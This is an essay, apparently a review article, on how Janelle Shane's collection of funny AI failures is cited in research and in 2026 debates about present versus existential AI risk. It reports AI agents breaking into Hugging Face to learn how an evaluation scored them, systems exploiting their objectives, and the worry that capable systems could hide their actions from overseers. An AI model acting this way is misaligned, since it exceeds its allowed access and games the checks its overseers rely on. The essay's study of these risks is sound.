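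They demonstrate this with a small experiment in which they trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. Testing it on more pictures with the original arrangement would not have revealed this.

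Geirhos and colleagues cite Shane's sheep in one sentence of a long paper, where they explain how backgrounds create shortcuts. They first cite an experiment in which networks failed to recognise cows on a beach, which shows that a network can miss an animal without its usual background. Shane's post supplies the reverse case, a green landscape with no animal in it that gets the caption "herd of grazing sheep" because the background can be enough by itself.

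The paper also gives a good reason to take Shane's odder photographs seriously. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test networks on data that differ systematically from the training data. Checking how a captioning service labels orange sheep, or sheep indoors, is an informal version of that test. The same kind of mistake can have serious consequences. The paper describes a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the picture. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

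### Can a funny failure be disarming?

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, include the sheep error in a catalogue of AI failures and assign it four codes. They cite Shane's original post, *Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?*, in an endnote. They want a standard way of describing failures so that people can respond to them better and prevent more of them.

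| What the code describes | Code for the sheep | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | CIM | A mental effect on individuals, such as a changed belief |
| Human intent | AA | Accidental: nobody could reasonably have foreseen it |
| Preventability | PS | Preventable with some difficulty |
| Stage of introduction | LE | Development |

The "accidental" code is debatable. Geirhos and colleagues point out that researchers had long known about this kind of bias in image collections. If so, someone could have foreseen the sheep error, and the right code would be negligence. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their judgements of intent and preventability are partly subjective.

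In the same paragraph, they warn that some failures seem so harmless that casual observers see "cute behaviour rather than failures". One example is a robot on the International Space Station that stopped obeying the astronauts. The comparison with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was so hard to resist that it obscured the real danger of a computer failing in space. They use the word "disarming" for two other cases, a text generator's weird descriptions of Bitcoin and an AI's predictions of pornography searches, and cite sources other than Shane for both. Her sheep example appears a few lines later, so the warning plausibly covers it too, but it is not a criticism of her blog.

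Scott and Yampolskiy use her work to support their case for concern. They cite *when algorithms surprise us* alongside Lehman and colleagues to argue that evolved programs are so good at breaking rules that they suggest "a path towards unbounded risk". They also cite her post about asking an image program for the opposite of guacamole as a sign that AI systems doing complex human tasks will fail in very unpredictable ways.

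Shane defends glitches because they reveal weaknesses in a model that its correct answers don't show, as with the spotless giraffe. "This is why glitch art is important," she told Scientific American.

She could be right about this even if Scott and Yampolskiy are right about casual observers. They offer no evidence of how observers react. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer fits their description fairly well, having finished Shane's book feeling comforted about jobs, but Ben Myers used her giraffe post to work out why image generators kept giving him thumbs. Finding out which reaction is more common would take an experiment on readers.

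A joke is probably less disarming when it comes with its explanation. Someone who knows that the sheep program relied on the grass can ask what the next medical program relies on, a question that would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia detector.

The literary scholar Michael Falk raises a similar worry in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020). He notes that amusing stories about bad AI "reassure us that the machines haven't outsmarted us yet", but he thinks the reassurance is a mistake, because stupid machines are already in use and can do harm without outwitting anybody. An image recogniser with 1,000 categories, for instance, has to put whatever it is shown into one of them, and will confidently give absurd answers. This is close to the first of Shane's five principles, that AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough, but Falk doesn't cite her, so the resemblance isn't evidence that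 she influenced him.

### Bias, hype and squirrels

Only a few works on the usual concerns of AI ethics clearly draw on Shane, although some recent books may also do so. The closest on bias is the paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who connect shortcuts with face recognition that makes more errors on minority groups and with a hiring program that favoured men. But they take those cases from other people and cite Shane only for the sheep example.

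On hype, *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) cites her book once, next to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, as a popular work that describes "monumentally unintelligent" output. The paper's argument would be the same without the citation. Tsimenidis also thought that progress towards human-level AI was starting to level off, two years before ChatGPT came out. A collection of silly mistakes is poor support for that forecast, since it shows what some existing programs got wrong but gives very little evidence of what later ones will be able to do.

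Writers have used AI Weirdness most substantially in the argument over whether chatbots are sentient. Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it* responds to the claims about LaMDA by arguing that such programs will describe other inner lives just as enthusiastically, and quotes Shane's squirrel interview as evidence.

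## Does its focus on present failures play down future risks?

Shane's 2019 talk and book do play down long-term risk, mainly because she expected AI to stay weak for the foreseeable future. That forecast was wrong, but her explanation of why AI fails has held up better, and it gives more reason to worry about powerful systems than she took from it at the time.

### Two claims in ten minutes

In her April 2019 TED talk, Shane says the danger of AI is "not that it's going to rebel against us" but that it will do exactly what people ask. She adds that it is nowhere near smart enough to rebel. Her book, published that November, makes low capability the main danger. TechTalks' review, *A guide to understanding AI's weirdness* (2020), quotes her as writing that "for the foreseeable future" the trouble will be that AI is not smart enough. Disaster scenarios, she wrote, assume critical thinking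 and a humanlike understanding of the world that AI would not have in that period. The first of her five principles is also that the danger lies in AI not being smart enough, but it has no time limit.

An AI system can cause harm by doing exactly what people ask when they ask for the wrong thing, or by not being capable enough to do what they ask. The talk has examples of both, and a more capable system would avoid only some of these failures.

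Shane describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a driver used Tesla's autopilot on city streets. Tesla had designed it for highways, where cars approach trucks from behind. When a truck drove across in front of the car, the system apparently mistook the truck's side for a road sign. With better image recognition, the car would have braked. By contrast, if Amazon's résumé sorter had been better at imitating the company's past hiring, it would have copied the bias against women more faithfully.

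The same goes for the programs that recommend posts and videos on Facebook and YouTube. They maximise clicks and views, and recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry is one way to get them. Shane points out that the programs have no concept of what this content is. But a program that understood it and still maximised clicks would recommend the same kind of content, and would probably choose it better.

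An example with invented numbers shows how much capability matters here. Suppose one video in a thousand is a conspiracy theory that attracts more clicks than anything else, and the program recommends the most clickable video among those it has time to compare. If it compares 10 random videos, it finds at least one conspiracy theory about 1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰). If it compares 5,000, the figure is about 99 per cent. The objective is the same in both cases, and the weaker program is safer only because it compares fewer videos.

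In 2020, Physics World's reviewer thought AI's tendency to behave in ways its creators never intended was a more serious problem than its stupidity. The book covers both problems, but "not smart enough" describes only the stupidity.

"Exactly what we ask" needs some qualification too. The researchers in Shane's talk had asked for an AI that recognised a fish, the tench, but it learned to look for the fingers of people holding the fish up. In the training photographs, a rule about fingers worked about as well as a rule about fish, so training could not rule it out. Mounk's interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a related contrast between traditional programs and neural networks. A traditional program can go wrong by following its instructions too literally, and a programmer can then find the bad instruction and fix it. But nobody writes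 a neural network's rules by hand, so there may be no such instruction to fix.

### Where the attention goes

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from that October, Ball asked why a junior researcher's resignation had set off such a panic when others had given the same warning for years. He answered that the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

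Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that the heads of several AI companies joined the warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender had made a similar case in May, giving environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers as examples of what the companies would rather people ignored.

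Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, takes the position closest to Shane's. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her complaint that technology leaders advertise "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" systems "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". Shane ended her 2019 talk similarly, telling the audience to prepare for present-day AI and forget the all-knowing AI of science fiction. But her reason was that AI was weak, whereas Gebru accuses companies of using fear to avoid the law.

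Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, a review of the year from 6 December, is harsher. He writes that companies preparing to sell shares inflated their valuations with tales of a product that could destroy all life, and that Coxon's only evidence was a belief that science fiction must be true. In the passage he quotes, Coxon says that everyone who writes science fiction about AI sees a big risk. That is a poor argument, because novels in which nothing goes wrong are hard to sell. Salvaggio also wrongly says that Coxon had only ever worked at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says Coxon spent about three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus thinks the focus on doom has made AI's real harms worse, but he accepts that some of what Coxon said is true.

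Most of these arguments are about motive. An executive who profits from a warning deserves suspicion, but the warning could still be correct.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a version of this argument that is easier to check because it is about policymakers. He argues that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by pointing to a much bigger future danger, where tobacco companies called for more research. He says that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and, seconds later, praised its voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

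The order of events fits his account, but it also fits others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps, including the claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that hype and investment distract from present harms. In place of the first claim, it offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it could also explain why politicians talked differently in 2023 than in 2021. The analysis questions whether investment necessarily distracts anyone, but accepts that executives could distract people by opposing regulation and recommending self-regulation.

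### The same mistake in a stronger system

AI safety researchers tend to see the failures Shane collects as early cases of the alignment problem. Krakovna and colleagues argued this in 2020, warning that a small mistake in an objective matters more as algorithms get better at exploiting it. On this view, the falling tower is funny because it is weak and confined to a simulation.

One case involved much stronger systems. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation scored them. Shane's own explanation fits the break-in much better than a film plot does, since pursuing a score can lead agents to break rules without any wish to be free. From outside,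 though, the break-in looks like the rebellion she told her audience not to expect.

Someone can accept that capable systems will exploit their objectives and still reasonably doubt that this will lead to extinction, expecting people to notice, shut the systems down and write better objectives. Those who worry about extinction reply that a capable enough system could hide what it was doing, or act too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shane's examples can't settle that disagreement, because her programs were too weak to do either.

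Present and future harm are also linked in a way that doesn't depend on alignment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories might make it harder for a country to deal with a deadly pandemic. If so, someone who works on today's recommenders is also working on long-term risk, whatever they think about superintelligence.

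### The comfort of a six-legged cat

The third position is that laughing at weak systems makes people complacent about strong ones. Scott and Yampolskiy came close to it in 2019, when they warned that people may see cute behaviour where they should see a failure. They worried that people would reason from "AI can't do this" to "AI won't be able to do this". Shane encouraged that reasoning in the introduction to her book. In an extract published by Outlook Business, she says her experiments can teach people what AI "likely won't be capable of doing in my lifetime or yours", which is a much longer forecast than those experiments could support.

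Eden (2024), in *Book Review*, enjoyed the book's silly examples but found it "somewhat dated", and described a couple of years as an aeon in AI. A reader who last thought about AI in 2019 would not know that the book has aged.

The opposite mistake, exaggerating AI's abilities, also does harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that it has encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before the technology is ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its wrong answers. Mockery might help with that. Salvaggio describes part of Bender's work as "ridicule-as-praxis", meaning that she uses making fun of AI as a method.

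Both worries can be right because they are about different beliefs, one about how reliable a system is and the other about how much it can do at its best. The same program might prove a theorem and then cite a paper that doesn't exist. Funny mistakes are good at teaching people to check citations, but they are a bad way to learn what the program is capable of.

### Five headlines

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who have just read about it should take those harms less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

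One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

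The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction argument is right.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
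| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give three or four false positives on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

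Six of the seven changes go against the distraction argument, though only one of them is statistically significant. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which is not quite statistically significant. It didn't happen again in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. In June people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

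This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and cites this experiment to say that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". But someone rating their worries can give both extinction and bias an eight, while a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It treats as open questions the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are the effects that matter to Kayser-Bril.

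Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention for long anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had failed to mobilise people for long, and suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon got a great deal of attention ten months later, and if that attention lasts, their conclusion may need revising. Their explanation is still encouraging for Shane's approach, because far more people will have to check an image caption than will encounter a superintelligence.

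Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether funny failures make people less worried about powerful AI. Their design would suit that question well if five AI Weirdness posts replaced the headlines.

### The worm in 2026

Shane's comparison with an earthworm is no longer a useful guide to what AI can do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The next month, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released a computer-checkable proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing.

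Shane could fairly reply that proving theorems is not the "humanlike understanding of the world" she wrote about in 2019. But a disaster probably would not require humanlike understanding. A system that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective could be dangerous without it, as her own account of the recommenders suggests.

The proofs also weaken her later advice. In an interview that Scientific American ran in a special edition in March 2025, Shane said generative AI was a bad choice for anything "where having the correct answer would be important". She reasoned that nothing in a model's training fundamentally ties its output to accuracy. That reasoning is now incomplete, because developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward them for correct ones.

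In mathematics, a proof checker provides the tie she said was missing. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has an independent 1 per cent chance of being correct. In 300 attempts, the model has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), which the checker will identify. Without the checker, someone who chose an attempt at random would be right 1 per cent of the time.

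In the same interview, Shane praised this arrangement in drug discovery, where AI suggests promising combinations and researchers test them in the laboratory. Her advice works better as a rule against using answers that nobody can check. It still holds for the mushroom books she mentioned, because readers can check those only by eating the mushrooms.

She was also right in 2019 that AI struggles as tasks become broader. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by humans.

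Shane argued for pranking AI because its mistakes are glaringly obvious when, for example, a cat has six legs. These failures are less funny, and they can be harder to spot because a report that leaves out the main finding can look perfectly normal. Shane wrote in 2019 that AI needs human overseers who know how it tends to go wrong. For work like Epoch AI's, overseers would also have to know the subject well enough to have written the report themselves.
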